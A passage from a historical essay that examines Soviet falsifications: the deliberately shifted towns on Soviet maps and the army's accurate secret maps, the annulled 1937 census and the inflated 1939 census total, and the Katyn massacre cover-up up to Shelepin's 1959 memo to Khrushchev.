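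The maps shifted two other places in a similar way. Sestroretsk, northwest of Leningrad, appears on the correct side of the 30° meridian in 1962 but on the wrong side in both 1967 publications. Logashkino, a settlement near the East Siberian Sea, appears on the other side of the 154° meridian on maps made after 1965. It also appears on the opposite bank of the Alazeya River, an error any resident could have spotted without knowing the settlement's coordinates. The American geographer Mark Monmonier later used Logashkino as an example in *How to Lie with Maps* (1991).

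These moves could all have been small. At Salmi's latitude, seven minutes of longitude is about six kilometers. Logashkino needed to move only three kilometers to cross its meridian. Sestroretsk needed to move less than two, which is under a millimeter on a map at 1:2,500,000. People noticed because all three places lie within seven minutes of a printed meridian. On a map with meridians every two degrees, only about one place in nine is that close. Mapmakers may have moved many towns that were in the middle of a grid square just as far without anyone remarking on it.

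The atlases do not fully fit either the official rule or the official confession. The 1965 rule applied to maps more detailed than 1:1,000,000, but the joint world map was at 1:2,500,000, where an error of a few kilometers has little military use. Brunner calls the shifts a senseless game that could not have improved anyone's security. If Salmi was in the right place in 1954 and 1962, "virtually all maps" for fifty years is also too broad a description of this kind of falsification, because at least some of the moving of towns began later than the secrecy.

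A difference between two maps doesn't prove falsification either. On a Polish map of 1925, the Bug River runs through the citadel at Brest-Litovsk, while a Soviet military map of 1986 shows it farther west because the river had moved. Brunner cites a witness, the cartographer Wolfgang Pillewizer, who reported that in 1939 Soviet troops diverted the Bug through ditches before the Germans arrived. The river was to be the new border, so the diversion put the ground west of the citadel on the Soviet side.

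### The maps the army used

While publishers were enlarging an almost empty base map, the Soviet military was producing some of the most detailed maps in the world. David Watt, a map librarian at the British Ministry of Defence, estimated that the military made more than 1.1 million different maps. They covered nearly the whole world at 1:200,000, all of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe at 1:25,000, and many foreign cities at 1:10,000, which showed individual buildings. The NATO Defense College puts the number of foreign towns and cities mapped at over 2,000.

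The army needed this detail because it planned to move large numbers of tanks over unfamiliar ground. Its maps gave the width of roads, the spacing of trees and the load that a bridge could carry. The army could lose tanks if the figure for a bridge was false, so it had a strong incentive to keep the figures right. John Davies, a retired British software developer who compared the Soviet maps with British ones, found that a 1984 sheet of Chatham showed the dockyard where the Royal Navy built submarines. British maps of the time left that area blank, so Britain was also hiding from its own public a place that its adversary had mapped.

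The Soviet Union also needed accurate maps at home, to build roads and cities. The civilian service Postnikov describes made a third set for engineers and planners, which was accurate enough for construction but omitted anything strategic. Davis and Kent note that the civilian agency issued the distorted tourist plans and also made detailed city plans, which were as secret as the army's.

### What the separation cost

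City planners had to work around the secrecy every day, as Michael Gentile describes in a 2010 essay in Baltic Worlds. A city's master plan usually existed in only one or two copies, so whenever the authorities had to approve a building, the architects copied the relevant part by hand. Census officials, who needed maps to divide cities among their interviewers, got special secret ones that showed little except streets and house numbers. The map that Kazakhstan used for its 1999 census, eight years after the Soviet Union ended, was a single hand-drawn copy.

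Travelers got maps with variable scales, wrong angles and only some of the streets, and East German hikers often complained. East Germany also had to pay for two versions of its detailed maps. Brunner estimates that only about 5% of the population could see even the degraded version, which was made for civilian administrators.

Some of these problems outlasted the Soviet state. GeoCarta's *Russia Publishes Erroneous Maps To Keep Foreigners Guessing* (2005) quotes a newspaper account of Bruce Morrow, an oil engineer at a joint venture between BP and Russian investors. Morrow worked from maps on which someone had blotted out the latitude and longitude and turned the grid away from true north. "It was like a game," Morrow said of trying to read them. In 2001, Kazakh customs and security officials questioned Gentile over a tourist map that Gentile had tried to mail to Sweden. The map was already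 public, but the officials were concerned about Gentile's handwritten corrections to the bus routes, which no one had approved.

### Who knew before 1988

Ordinary users knew that something was wrong because the maps didn't match the streets. Around 1990, East German map publishers began printing "Undistorted" on their covers, which makes sense as advertising only if customers already knew about the distortion. Civilian cartographers knew more. Postnikov said they knew the military mapmakers personally and knew what their main task was.

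Foreign specialists also knew much about the falsification. West German cartographers found inconsistencies when they tried to use Soviet atlases to make their own. US Army specialists documented changes in the mapped positions of Salmi and Logashkino. Brunner dates their discovery to the early 1980s, but the article Brunner cites for it, "Soviet Cartographic Falsification," appeared in *The Military Engineer* in 1970, about three years after the 1967 atlas and eighteen years before Yashchenko's interview.

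The CIA was fairly relaxed about the distortions. In *The Soviet Atlas as a Source*, a confidential article that cites atlases up to 1965, Terechow ranked Soviet atlases among the best in the world and said that staff consulted them every day. Terechow warned only that taking precise coordinates from them would be "somewhat precarious." Deletions could even be useful, because if a Siberian town and its roads vanished between editions, Terechow explained, an experienced analyst would assume the change was deliberate and look for a reason, such as a report of nuclear scientists moving there.

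Terechow also describes a Soviet atlas volume in which censors had removed sensitive information from the main maps but forgotten the more detailed inset maps of cities and other important areas. US intelligence borrowed one of only two copies in the country and reprinted it in February 1943.

*The Best Map of Moscow*, by Baclawski, describes a street map that the CIA made, originally for US Embassy staff. Even Soviet militiamen found it useful when dealing with car accidents. When Allan Mustard arrived at the embassy as a new diplomat in the 1980s, he received a CIA atlas that showed every street, and Muscovites could not buy anything comparable.

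Yashchenko therefore told foreign governments little they could not already have worked out. But he confirmed in the interview that the errors were deliberate and named who had ordered them, whereas a tourist with a bad map might have blamed careless printers.

### Whether the maps fooled a foreign army

The German army in 1941 is the best candidate for a victim of false Soviet maps. Brunner writes that Soviet agents passed it false maps, and that in the battle for Moscow its maps showed good roads and villages where there were ravines and swamps. Brunner's source is a 1950 book on the Soviet marshals, and German military records would be better evidence. Even if the story is true, those maps were a wartime trick on a particular enemy, unlike the bad city plans that the state sold to its own citizens for decades.

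Brunner concludes that the 1965 rules had no benefit during the Cold War, because NATO had accurate maps and only the population at home suffered. That is probably right about the distortion, since satellites could supply the true position of any town. The Soviet Union had launched its own first spy satellite in 1962, so its military had reason to know this when it tightened the rules. But keeping detailed maps away from foreigners must have been worth something before satellites, since American offices in 1943 were desperate for any recent map of the country, though moving the towns added little to that protection.

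### How the accurate maps got out

The army guarded its own set closely. Aivars Beldavs, who used the secret maps as a Soviet soldier in the 1980s, told Miller that soldiers signed for each map and had to return the pieces if it was destroyed. But the system depended on the officers who ran it, and they could profit by selling the maps. By 1989 an American dealer was collecting crates of secret maps at a helipad. In Latvia, officers ordered to destroy or recycle their stock sold thirteen rail cars of maps to Beldavs's shop.

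Oil and telecommunications companies bought the maps, as did aid groups and scientists working in remote regions, according to National Geographic (2017). The US military used them in Afghanistan in 2001. The army had kept the maps because they were accurate, and the buyers wanted them for the same reason, whether or not they cared about exposing Soviet falsehoods.

A falsifier who still has to act in the world needs to keep an accurate record, and the more people who have to use it, the more copies there are to leak. Leaks may still not reveal everything, because the state gave its own officers only what it thought they needed. The *Baltic Worlds* essay shows that even the secret maps were false in places. Seversk, a closed nuclear city of more than 100,000 people, was still missing from the military map of its area in 1991. The sheet for Tartu, in Estonia, shows an air base as empty grassland,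 although a map of Uppsala in the same series shows the Swedish airfield. Near Daugavpils, in Latvia, the map shows the true landscape up to a main road and a blank area on the other side. Anyone who bought that sheet in the 1990s got the censored version, and Gentile exposed the missing air base by comparing the sheet with a satellite image on Google Earth.

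## The Soviet censuses of 1937 and 1939

Stalin announced the size of the Soviet population before the country took its first census in ten years, on January 6, 1937. The census found about 162 million people. The government rejected the result, took another census in January 1939, and published a total of about 170 million.

### A total that fell short

From 1929 the state forced peasants into collective farms, and in 1932 and 1933 a famine killed millions, above all in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, the Volga region and the North Caucasus. Official population figures did not reflect the famine. Stalin (1934) told a party congress that the population had grown from 160.5 million at the end of 1930 to 168 million at the end of 1933. In December 1935 he put the annual increase at about three million, or "one whole Finland" (Stalin, 1935). The second five-year plan assumed a population of 180.7 million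 by the end of 1937. Specialists preparing the 1937 census expected 170 to 172 million, according to *Население Советского Союза 1922–1991* (Andreev, Darskii and Kharkova, 1993), which reconstructs Soviet population history from archives.

*The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts 2001) reports that the statisticians' population estimate for the start of 1934 was 160,465,200, and that it showed a decline during 1933. Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the state statistics office, recalled that when Stalin was given the estimate, he added about eight million to it and told the head of the office that he himself knew which figure to give.

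On February 11, 1937, the office's new head, Ivan Kraval, told Stalin and the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the preliminary total was 162,003,225 (the final total was 162,039,470). *1937 - Report on the Census* blamed the gap on the office's "steeply inflated" running tally between censuses and on the registry offices that recorded births and deaths. The report also said that the population was growing faster than those of England, Germany, France and the United States. It came close to naming the real cause by noting that the worst figures came from farming regions where resistance to the collective farms had been strongest.

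The government sent out inspectors to find the people the census had supposedly missed. In Kazakhstan they chose 23 districts with the steepest declines and treated every doubtful case as an omission, but could get the undercount there no higher than 0.99%. Their final report still gave 4.7% for the whole republic. Two officials of the census bureau then proposed a national total of 168.5 million, almost exactly the figure expected from the running tally. Andreev and colleagues, who found these files, consider the proposal plainly implausible. They cite a later study that estimated the real undercount at about 450,000 people, or 0.3%.

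On September 25, 1937, the government declared the census invalid. The state shot Kraval the next day, according to statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. Tolts counts three successive heads of the statistics office executed between 1937 and 1939. Many other statisticians went to prison.

Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, used the archives of the census organizations and reports from local registry offices to study the census campaign and how people responded to it. The form included a question about religion, unlike that of any other Soviet census, and more than half of the adults who answered it said they were believers. This result, like the total, was unwelcome. Stalin had personally edited the questions, but the leadership evidently could not control the answers.

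The annulment of the 1937 census also required changes to other publications. A 1936 textbook on censuses had praised the plans for the 1937 count, so its two authors had to attack them in the 1940 edition. As late as 1987, an official bibliography of Soviet censuses listed no census between 1926 and 1939.

### Working out the gap

Simple arithmetic connects any two population totals:

*P*₂ = *P*₁ + *B* − *D* + *M*

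*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the populations at an earlier and a later date, and *B*, *D* and *M* are the births, deaths and net migration (arrivals minus departures) between those dates. Anyone who falsifies one of these five numbers has to change at least one of the others to keep the equation true.

The 1926 census found 147.0 million people. Over the next ten years the official tally recorded 21.3 million more births than deaths, so the 1937 census should have found 168.3 million. It found 162.0 million, which left 6.3 million people unaccounted for.

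Such a gap could arise only if the census missed people, people left the country, or the registry offices missed more deaths than births. In a March 1937 memo, Kurman attributed as much of the gap as he could to the first two explanations, which were safer, suggesting that the census had missed about a million people and that two million had emigrated. Andreev and colleagues found no other documents to support emigration on that scale and used a figure of 200,000. Most of the gap therefore came from unrecorded deaths.

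The archives show how that happened. In 1933 the Kiev morgue took in 9,472 bodies that had been lying around the city, and officials registered only 3,991 of them. Inspectors found that registry offices had run out of books for recording deaths that year, but had never run out of books for births.

However, the 6.3 million is not an estimate of the famine's death toll. The tally already included the famine deaths that the offices recorded, and the offices also missed births and deaths in ordinary years.

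The gap is much larger if Stalin's claims are used. He claimed that there were 168 million people at the end of 1933 and that the population was growing by three million a year, so the 1937 census should have found 177 million. The table compares that total with the other figures, in millions.

| | Start of 1934 | Change over three years | January 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's claims | 168.0 | +9.0 | 177.0 |
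| Statistics office's unpublished estimate, then the census | 160.5 | +1.5 | 162.0 |
| Andreev and colleagues | 156.8 | +5.7 | 162.5 |

Stalin's figures were 15 million higher than the census count, and the reconstruction by Andreev and colleagues shows roughly why. The official figure for the start of 1933, 165.7 million, was already 2.8 million too high. Another 8.4 million came from 1933 alone, when Stalin claimed growth of 2.3 million but the population fell by 6.1 million. Exaggerated growth from 1934 to 1936 added 3.3 million, and the remaining half million is roughly the number of people the census missed.

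The statisticians' secret estimate for 1934 was therefore also wrong, by about 3.7 million. It was much more accurate than Stalin's figure, but they had based it on the same defective death records.

### How the 1939 census reached 170 million

Some officials expected the new census to fall short as well. Pavel Popov, a former head of the statistics office, warned Stalin and Molotov that it might contradict the population figure Molotov had announced for 1933. Foreign publications, including those of the League of Nations, had reprinted that figure. Popov feared that fascists and Trotskyists would treat the difference as proof that Soviet policy had shrunk the population, and he wanted to deal with it before the results came out. Because the League's volumes still contained the earlier false figure, the next false figure had to agree with it.

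The organizers took the count seriously. According to statmuseum.ru, only 1,187 of about half a million census takers failed to start work on time. Local offices encrypted the forms before sending them to counting centers in Moscow, Leningrad and Kharkiv. The internal total was 167.3 million, but on March 10, 1939, Stalin told another party congress that the population was 170 million.

Andreev and colleagues reconstructed how the officials closed the difference. The figures are in thousands.

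| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Internal count | | 167,309 |
| People added from control forms | +1,142 | 168,451 |
| A flat 1% for people missed | +1,685 | 170,136 |
| Increase before publication in 1939, never explained | +331 | 170,467 |
| Increase by 1956, officially for the Far North and minor corrections | +90 | 170,557 |

A control form was a slip for someone whom the main count might have missed, such as a traveler. Clerks were supposed to look for each person in the main forms and add anyone they couldn't find. But the total with these additions was already in a memo to Stalin dated March 21, ten days before the clerks' deadline to finish checking. The memo lists 4,569,000 control forms and 1,142,000 expected additions, which is a quarter, to the nearest thousand. Someone had apparently picked a fraction that would produce the number Stalin had announced. The additions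 came to 6.8 people per thousand, compared with 3.8 in 1959 and 1.4 in 1970, when people moved around more and the clerks should have had more to add.

Scholars still disagree about how much the official count was inflated. Tolts, in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* (2020), compares the main estimates of the true population: 167.6 million (Andrei Volkov), 168.6 million (Sergei Maksudov) and 168.9 million (Andreev and colleagues). By these estimates, the official figure of 170.6 million was inflated by between 1.7 and 3 million people, or 1.0% to 1.7%. The scholars disagree mostly about how many of the additions were legitimate. Andreev and colleagues accepted a little over half of the people added from control forms and a 0.3% allowance for people missed, while Volkov accepted neither.

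Tolts favors the low figure because the 1939 instructions could lead census takers to count someone twice. Census takers had to include everyone who had slept in a building, as well as the building's residents who had spent that night elsewhere in the same city, so a person who stayed with a friend across town could appear on two forms. The 1959 instructions prevented this double counting.

The infant counts also suggest overcounting in 1939. Censuses usually miss some infants, and Andreev and colleagues had to raise the number under age one by 2.1% for 1937 and 4.0% for 1959, but lower it by 0.8% for 1939. The flat 1% increase can't fully explain this, because the infant count looks unusually complete even without it. Tolts admits having no way to quantify the double counting, so Volkov's estimate is plausible but not established.

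The officials also took the census forms of 758,743 prisoners in Russian labor camps and added about half to Ukraine's count and half to Kazakhstan's. This hid some of the famine losses in both republics and the number of prisoners in the camp regions. The transferred prisoners made up 1.2% of Ukraine's official population and 6.1% of Kazakhstan's. The transfers also distorted the official balance of men and women, because all of the prisoners assigned to Ukraine and most of those assigned to Kazakhstan were men. In Kazakhstan, the transferred men made up almost a tenth of the official male population.

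### What an outsider could calculate

Even the inflated total contradicted Stalin's earlier claims, and a newspaper reader who remembered them could have noticed. Stalin had said that the population was 168 million at the end of 1933 and was growing by about three million a year, which would have made it about 183 million by January 1939. The published total of 170.5 million implied growth of only about half a million a year.

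In *The Population of the Soviet Union* (1946), the American demographer Frank Lorimer did the calculation more carefully. He had the published totals for 1926 and 1939, birth and death figures for the late 1920s, and scattered information about later birth and death rates. The growth rate in the five-year plan implied a population of 184 million in January 1939, 13.5 million more than the census reported.

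To estimate how many people had died, Lorimer assumed that death rates fell steadily between the 1926 and 1939 censuses and calculated the population at the start of 1934 from each. Working forward from 1926 gave 163.6 million, and working backward from 1939 gave 158.1 million. Without a disaster in between, the two results should have been about the same. Lorimer also applied normal death rates to everyone alive in 1926 and found about 4.8 million fewer people aged 12 and over in 1939 than should have survived. Lorimer concluded that there had been some 5 million more deaths than normal.

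Published data on ethnic groups showed that the number of Kazakhs had fallen by 869,000, when average growth would have added 631,000, a shortfall of 1.5 million. Some had fled to China or elsewhere in Central Asia, but Lorimer thought heavy loss of life was the only reasonable conclusion. The transfer of prisoners' forms did not affect this calculation, because it changed where people were recorded but not their nationality.

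With no evidence of when the deaths had happened, Lorimer assigned a third of them to 1932 and spread the rest over the years on either side, and called the result "highly arbitrary." These estimates show the population rising by about a million in 1933. Lorimer also couldn't rule out that ordinary death rates had been higher than the official statistics showed.

Lorimer's more serious mistake was to trust the 1939 total. He saw "every reason to suppose" that the well-organized census was as complete as the one in 1926. If the total had not been inflated, the gap between the two calculations would have been roughly 7 to 8 million instead of 5.5 million. A competent foreigner could therefore still discover a catastrophe from the falsified figures, but it looked smaller than it was.

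In 1951 a former head of a regional statistics office, writing in Munich under the name P. Galin, reported that officials had used the control forms to inflate the count. Another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied in 1953 that faking the basic totals of a census would be "so complicated and risky" that even the Soviet statistical apparatus had to avoid it. According to Tolts, most specialists sided with Marchenko until the archives opened. They trusted a false number because they relied on the same intuition about big lies as the toy calculation earlier. Marchenko was right that a fully consistent false census would have been very hard to produce, but the officials had settled for an inconsistent one.

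### What the archives added

Enough of the 1937 census files survived for the historian V. V. Tsaplin to publish the population total of 162.0 million in 1989. Most Soviet statisticians had believed that the state destroyed the results, and the website statmuseum.ru still says it did.

In the meantime the inflated 1939 total had produced another false number. A 1973 handbook gave the population at the start of 1937 as 163,772,000. Andreev and colleagues suspected that the compilers had not used the 1937 census at all, but had started from the 1939 total and subtracted the official natural increase since then. In thousands, that is

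170,557 − 3,279 − 3,362 − 145 = 163,771

which matches the handbook to within a thousand people. Later handbooks left the number out.

The archives also contained monthly records of deaths, which Lorimer had lacked. In the countryside of the Kiev region, an average of 11,700 people died each month between September 1932 and February 1933. The average rose to 73,000 over the next six months, then fell to 6,200 in the six months after that. The disaster extended well beyond Ukraine. Of 26 Russian territories with data for 1933, 14 had more deaths than births.

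With these records, Andreev and colleagues could apply the population identity to single years. For 1933, in thousands, they have

162,902 + 5,545 − 11,450 − 200 = 156,797

or about 11.5 million deaths, compared with 4.8 million the year before and 3.4 million the year after. Almost a quarter of all deaths in the decade fell in that one year.

These figures look more precise than they are, because the authors had to estimate how many births and deaths the offices missed each year, and they used the lowest available figure for emigration. Every additional emigrant would mean one fewer death, so if Kurman's two million had left, the ten-year death total would drop by 1.8 million. Their estimate of about 7 million lives lost to collectivization and famine, which Tolts cites, is still much better founded than anything Lorimer could have produced.

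The 1939 total also affects estimates of Soviet deaths in the Second World War. A historian who starts from the inflated figure will count people who never existed among the war dead. Andreev and colleagues started from a corrected figure and estimated 26 to 27 million deaths. Scholars have widely accepted this estimate, according to Harrison (2017) in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*.

### Whether the planners had better figures

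During the Cold War, Western economists wondered whether Soviet planners kept accurate books for themselves and published a false set. Abram Bergson, an American economist who spent decades reconstructing Soviet national income, argued that they did not keep two sets. Thousands of offices had to work from the same statistics, and keeping a second complete set consistent would have taken an enormous amount of work. The state could also withhold an embarrassing figure instead of falsifying it. Some direct evidence supported his view. The German army had captured a secret version of the 1941 economic plan, which later reached the United States, and its figures largely agreed with the published ones.

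Population statistics from the 1970s fit Bergson's argument. When infant mortality rose, the statistics office stopped publishing it. Life expectancy was more awkward, because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had announced in 1967 that it had reached 70 years. Tolts found that the office's usual two-year calculation gave 69 after rounding, so it switched to an unusual twelve-month period to get 70, which was misleading but didn't require a second set of books.

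The censuses are harder to reconcile with it, since officials had different population figures in private and in public. In 1934 the private figure was 160.5 million and the public one 168 million, and in 1939 they were 167.3 million and 170 million. But these were single totals, not complete alternative accounts, and the planners did not work from the more accurate ones. Kraval wrote that the published figure of 165.7 million for 1933 had been the basis for all later calculations. The 1937 result would hardly have been such a shock if the government had kept a full and accurate set of figures.

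The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin argued that even if the planners had only one set of books, it could be badly wrong, because factories overstated their output to meet their targets and passed off price increases as improvements in quality. The planners added up these reports and had no reliable way to correct them. In a 1987 article with the journalist Vasily Selyunin, Khanin estimated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, while the official figure was about ninetyfold.

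Population figures were also distorted, although more by disorganization and fear than by bonuses. In 1935 the registry offices of Tajikistan should have sent in 5,040 monthly reports, but only 1,266 arrived. The statisticians in Moscow knew that deaths were going unrecorded, but according to Andreev and colleagues they did not dare to estimate how many.

Amusing Planet's *The Soviet Census Debacle of 1937* (2020), a popular article that draws on Merridale, goes further and suggests that years of softened reports from statisticians led Stalin to underestimate the famine. This may be partly true, since even their secret population figure for 1934 was millions too high. But Kurman's story suggests that Stalin knew the announced figure was false, because he had increased it himself.

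The inflated 1939 total eventually misled the statistics office itself. In 1964, two of its employees calculated births and deaths for each year between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, in a study that the office never published. They accepted the 1939 total without correction and chose adjustments that understated the famine. They estimated 6.9 million deaths in 1933, about 4.6 million fewer than Andreev and colleagues later estimated.

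## Katyn and the secret protocols of 1939

In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot thousands of Polish prisoners and buried more than four thousand of them in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in western Russia. To blame Germany, the Soviet government moved the deaths to the autumn of 1941, when the German army held the area. It therefore had to invent more than a year of life for the prisoners.

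### The killings and the first explanations

Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland between them in September 1939. The NKVD put about 15,000 Polish officers, policemen and officials in three camps, at Kozelsk, Starobelsk and Ostashkov, and questioned them through the winter. On March 5, 1940, Stalin and five other Politburo members approved a proposal from Beria, the head of the NKVD, to shoot them. The proposal covered 14,700 men in the camps and another 11,000 people in prisons, according to Wasilewski's article on the documents, *Ujawnienie pakietu zamkniętego nr 1* (2023). In *Scurrilous Provocation*, a study of the party's secret file on the case, Gregory puts the number killed that April and May at about 22,000, including 4,421 at Katyn. The Katyn victims came from Kozelsk. About 400 men from the three camps survived.

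The Soviet government first had to explain the missing men in 1941, after Germany invaded and Stalin agreed to let Polish prisoners form an army. Its commander, Władysław Anders, couldn't find most of his officers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952), the report of a congressional inquiry, records the explanations that he and the Polish ambassador received. In November 1941 Stalin told the ambassador that the state had released everyone. In December he suggested that the officers had escaped to Manchuria. When the Germans announced on April 13, 1943, that they had found mass graves, Molotov, by then foreign minister, called the discovery archaeological remains, and there were in fact prehistoric tombs nearby. The Soviet side did not blame the Germans until after that, when it said they had captured the prisoners near Smolensk in 1941 and shot them.

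If the 1943 story was true, Soviet officials had no good reason to hide it from the Poles, who had been asking for nearly two years and had given Stalin a list of more than 3,000 names. The American committee concluded that the officials must have lied either in 1941 and 1942 or in 1943. Anyone who had followed the search could draw the same conclusion without evidence from the graves.

### What the Burdenko commission had to supply

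The Red Army retook Smolensk in September 1943, and a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko issued its findings on January 24, 1944. The commission said that the Poles had lived in three camps 25 to 45 kilometers west of Smolensk, called 1-ON, 2-ON and 3-ON, and had repaired roads until the Germans arrived. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History provides a translation, *Report of Soviet Special Commission* (1944).

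The account of these camps required a commandant who had escaped the Germans, and so could testify, but had lost all his prisoners to them. A Major Vetoshnikov testified that he had gone to Smolensk to ask for railway cars and had then been unable to get back. A railway official confirmed the request. But if Vetoshnikov did hold that post, he must have reported the loss to his superiors, who spent the next two years telling the Poles that they did not know where the men were.

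The commission's account of the shootings relied mainly on testimony from three women who had worked at a country house in the forest. They described trucks, shots at regular intervals, and two German corporals with blood on their clothes. They also named the German commander, a Lieutenant Colonel "Arnes."

The commission's hardest problem was that the Germans had found no papers on the bodies dated after the spring of 1940. It said the Germans had made about 500 Soviet prisoners of war dig up the bodies and remove the later papers, then shot the prisoners. The main witness, a Smolensk woman named Moskovskaya, said that one of these prisoners had escaped and hidden in her shed. By her account, she found him there in March 1943, but the work he described to her did not end until early April. The House committee noticed this discrepancy, and also that the commission never claimed to have found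 the bodies of the 500 prisoners. Gregory reports that the Politburo nevertheless proposed a memorial to them in May 1988.

The commission also produced nine papers with later dates, from six of the 925 bodies its experts examined. They included receipts for money deposited at camp 1-ON in April and May 1941 and an unsent postcard dated June 20, 1941. Since the Germans had supposedly removed such papers, the experts had to add that the Germans had searched the bodies carelessly.

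At least one of the nine documents fits the true sequence better than the false one. In a letter of September 1940, a woman in Warsaw asked the Soviet authorities where her husband was. If he was alive in a camp where prisoners could write postcards, it is odd that she had to ask. Perhaps the NKVD took a real letter from its own files without considering what it implied.

### What did not fit

The prisoners' mail was probably the strongest evidence against the commission's findings. A Polish bureau set up to trace the men received thousands of inquiries from their families, and no family reported news from later than May 1940. The authorities returned letters sent after that with a note that the addressee's whereabouts were unknown. The 400 survivors continued to correspond with their families, so wartime disruption can't explain why the others' mail stopped.

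Józef Mackiewicz, a Polish writer who visited the graves in 1943, pointed out to the House committee that Germany would have had difficulty faking the date of the killings. If 11,000 men had written home until 1941, 20,000 to 30,000 relatives in occupied Poland would have known the German date was wrong. The Germans were publishing the names of the dead, so each family could check for itself.

The latest papers found on the bodies also dated from spring 1940. In his last diary entry, on April 9, Major Adam Solski described being driven in a prison van to "some kind of summer resort" in the woods, where guards took his watch and wedding ring.

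Many of the bodies wore overcoats, scarves or winter underwear, which suits April in Smolensk better than August. Henry Cassidy, one of the Western correspondents whom the Soviet government took to Katyn in January 1944, recalled that the group had pointed out that the clothing didn't fit the Soviet dates. Officials then held back the report for a couple of days, "I suppose to be rewritten," Cassidy said. The commission's medical experts dated the shootings to between September and December 1941, but its witnesses had last seen Polish prisoners in September. If officials did extend the dates to account for the clothing, the new dates went beyond what the witnesses had reported.

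Two American officers held prisoner by the Germans, John Van Vliet and Donald Stewart, saw the graves in May 1943. Both noticed that the dead men's boots and uniforms showed little wear. They knew from their own captivity what a year in a camp did to clothing, and the dead men had supposedly been repairing roads for longer than that.

George Grobicki, a colonel who had been at Kozelsk, read the published list of exhumed bodies and found the men in the same groups in which they had left the camp. This would be a strange coincidence if they had worked together for another year and then died in a different operation, and it is hard to see how the Germans could have arranged it. Ferdinand Goetel, a Polish Red Cross visitor, testified that the German officer in charge of visitors asked why so many of the letters had the address "Kozelsk". If Goetel judged the officer correctly, the Germans didn't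 yet know that the camp had existed.

The state of the graves was also evidence against the story of the 500 searchers. The Croatian pathologist Edward Miloslavich found the bodies packed in layers and stuck together by decay, so that two workers took nearly an hour to free one. At that rate, 500 men could have removed 4,000 bodies in two long days, but they could not have put them back as the solid mass he found.

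### The case against Germany

Germany was a very plausible culprit. It had murdered huge numbers of people in the same region, often with a shot to the back of the head, and it had an obvious reason to lie. The CIA historian Fischer explains in *Stalin's Killing Field* that propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels hoped the graves would split the alliance against Germany. Even the Polish government in London, when it asked the Red Cross to investigate, said it was used to the lies of German propaganda. Stalin used the request as a pretext to break relations with the Polish government.

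The 7.65-millimeter cartridges were also German, made by the firm of Gustav Genschow. Its president told the House committee that the firm had exported such ammunition to Eastern Europe, and the committee concluded that both sides had access to it. The cartridges' German origin is therefore not direct evidence of who fired them. The Burdenko report gives the caliber but, surprisingly, doesn't mention the manufacturer.

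The German account also overstated the number of bodies. Germany announced 10,000, later 11,000, but the Polish Red Cross exhumed 4,143 and located another 110. The total of 4,253 is within 4% of Gregory's figure. The Burdenko commission kept the inflated figure of 11,000, probably because people would have asked where the other prisoners were if it had reported only 4,000 bodies.

Germany also chose the twelve doctors, mostly from occupied or allied countries, who dated the deaths to spring 1940. One of them, Vincenzo Palmieri, later testified that he had based his date on another member's research into growths inside the skulls. The Soviet experts examined bodies from the same graves and dated the burials about a year and a half later. A neutral reader in 1944 could reasonably have doubted both teams, but the evidence from the letters and clothing did not require trusting either.

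At the Nuremberg trial in 1946, Soviet prosecutors charged the Germans with killing 11,000 Polish officers at Katyn in September 1941. The commission's report had named a German commander, "Arnes", and this hurt its case. He was evidently Friedrich Ahrens, who came to court and testified that he had reached Katyn only in November 1941, and that his unit was a signal regiment, not the construction battalion in the report. Ahrens had a strong motive to deny the charge, but the Soviet prosecutor left Katyn out of his closing speech, and the tribunal made no finding on it. In 1972 the Politburo nevertheless told its ambassador in London to say that Nuremberg had found the Germans guilty of the massacre.

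### Who knew before 1990

The American committee heard 81 witnesses and unanimously concluded in July 1952 that the NKVD was responsible. Its members had political reasons to investigate, since the United States was fighting a communist army in Korea and both parties wanted Polish-American votes. The committee also accepted some poor evidence. A masked witness described seeing Soviet soldiers shoot 200 Poles in early November, although the killings took place in the spring. The committee believed that the Ostashkov prisoners had drowned on barges in the White Sea, but the NKVD had shot them, and later excavations found their graves at Mednoye. The evidence from Katyn was enough to disprove the Soviet account of the killings there, but not to establish what had happened to the men from the other two camps.

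Parts of the American government had known much earlier, and their silence protected the Soviet account for some years. George Earle, whom President Roosevelt had sent to collect information on Katyn, concluded in 1944 that the Soviets were responsible, and Roosevelt ordered him not to publish his conclusion. Van Vliet also blamed the Soviets in a 1945 report, which an American general suppressed. American archives released about 1,000 pages on the case in 2012, and The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the documents supported the long-held suspicion of a high-level cover-up in Washington.

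In 1981 Robert Poirier, a CIA analyst, studied German aerial photographs from 17 flights between 1941 and 1944. They showed that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans came but did not change during the German occupation. They also showed the NKVD bulldozing graves after the Germans had left. Poirier published his findings in the CIA's journal, and the public first heard of the photographs ten years later, after an antiques expert researching Katyn had taken copies to Poland.

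In the 1950s, the second edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* carried the false account blaming Germany for the Katyn massacre. Fischer writes that the Soviets removed Katyn from maps and official reference works during the Cold War, but does not name the editions. If that is right, Soviet editors went from falsifying the massacre to omitting it. Omission was probably safer, because readers could learn even from an article blaming Germany that someone had shot thousands of Polish officers at a particular place and time.

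In 1969 the government put Belorussia's national war memorial at Khatyn, one of more than a hundred villages there where the Germans had killed civilians. Many people suspected that officials chose it for its name, which foreigners easily confuse with Katyn. The similarity alone is weak evidence of that motive, though the Soviet hosts insisted on showing the memorial to President Nixon in 1974.

In 1981, Poland's Solidarity movement put up a monument that said only "Katyn, 1940," and the police confiscated it. The date implicated the Soviets, because German forces did not reach Katyn until 1941.

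### The file that Khrushchev kept

After 1940 hardly anyone needed an accurate account of Katyn, unlike the accurate maps that the Soviet army kept because it needed them. In March 1959 Alexander Shelepin, the head of the KGB, the NKVD's successor, sent Khrushchev a handwritten memo proposing to destroy most of the Katyn records. He wrote that the KGB held files on 21,857 people shot under the 1940 decision. He argued that the files had no operational or historical value and that "an accidental revelation could lead to unwelcome consequences." He wanted to keep only the minutes of the panels that had condemned the prisoners.

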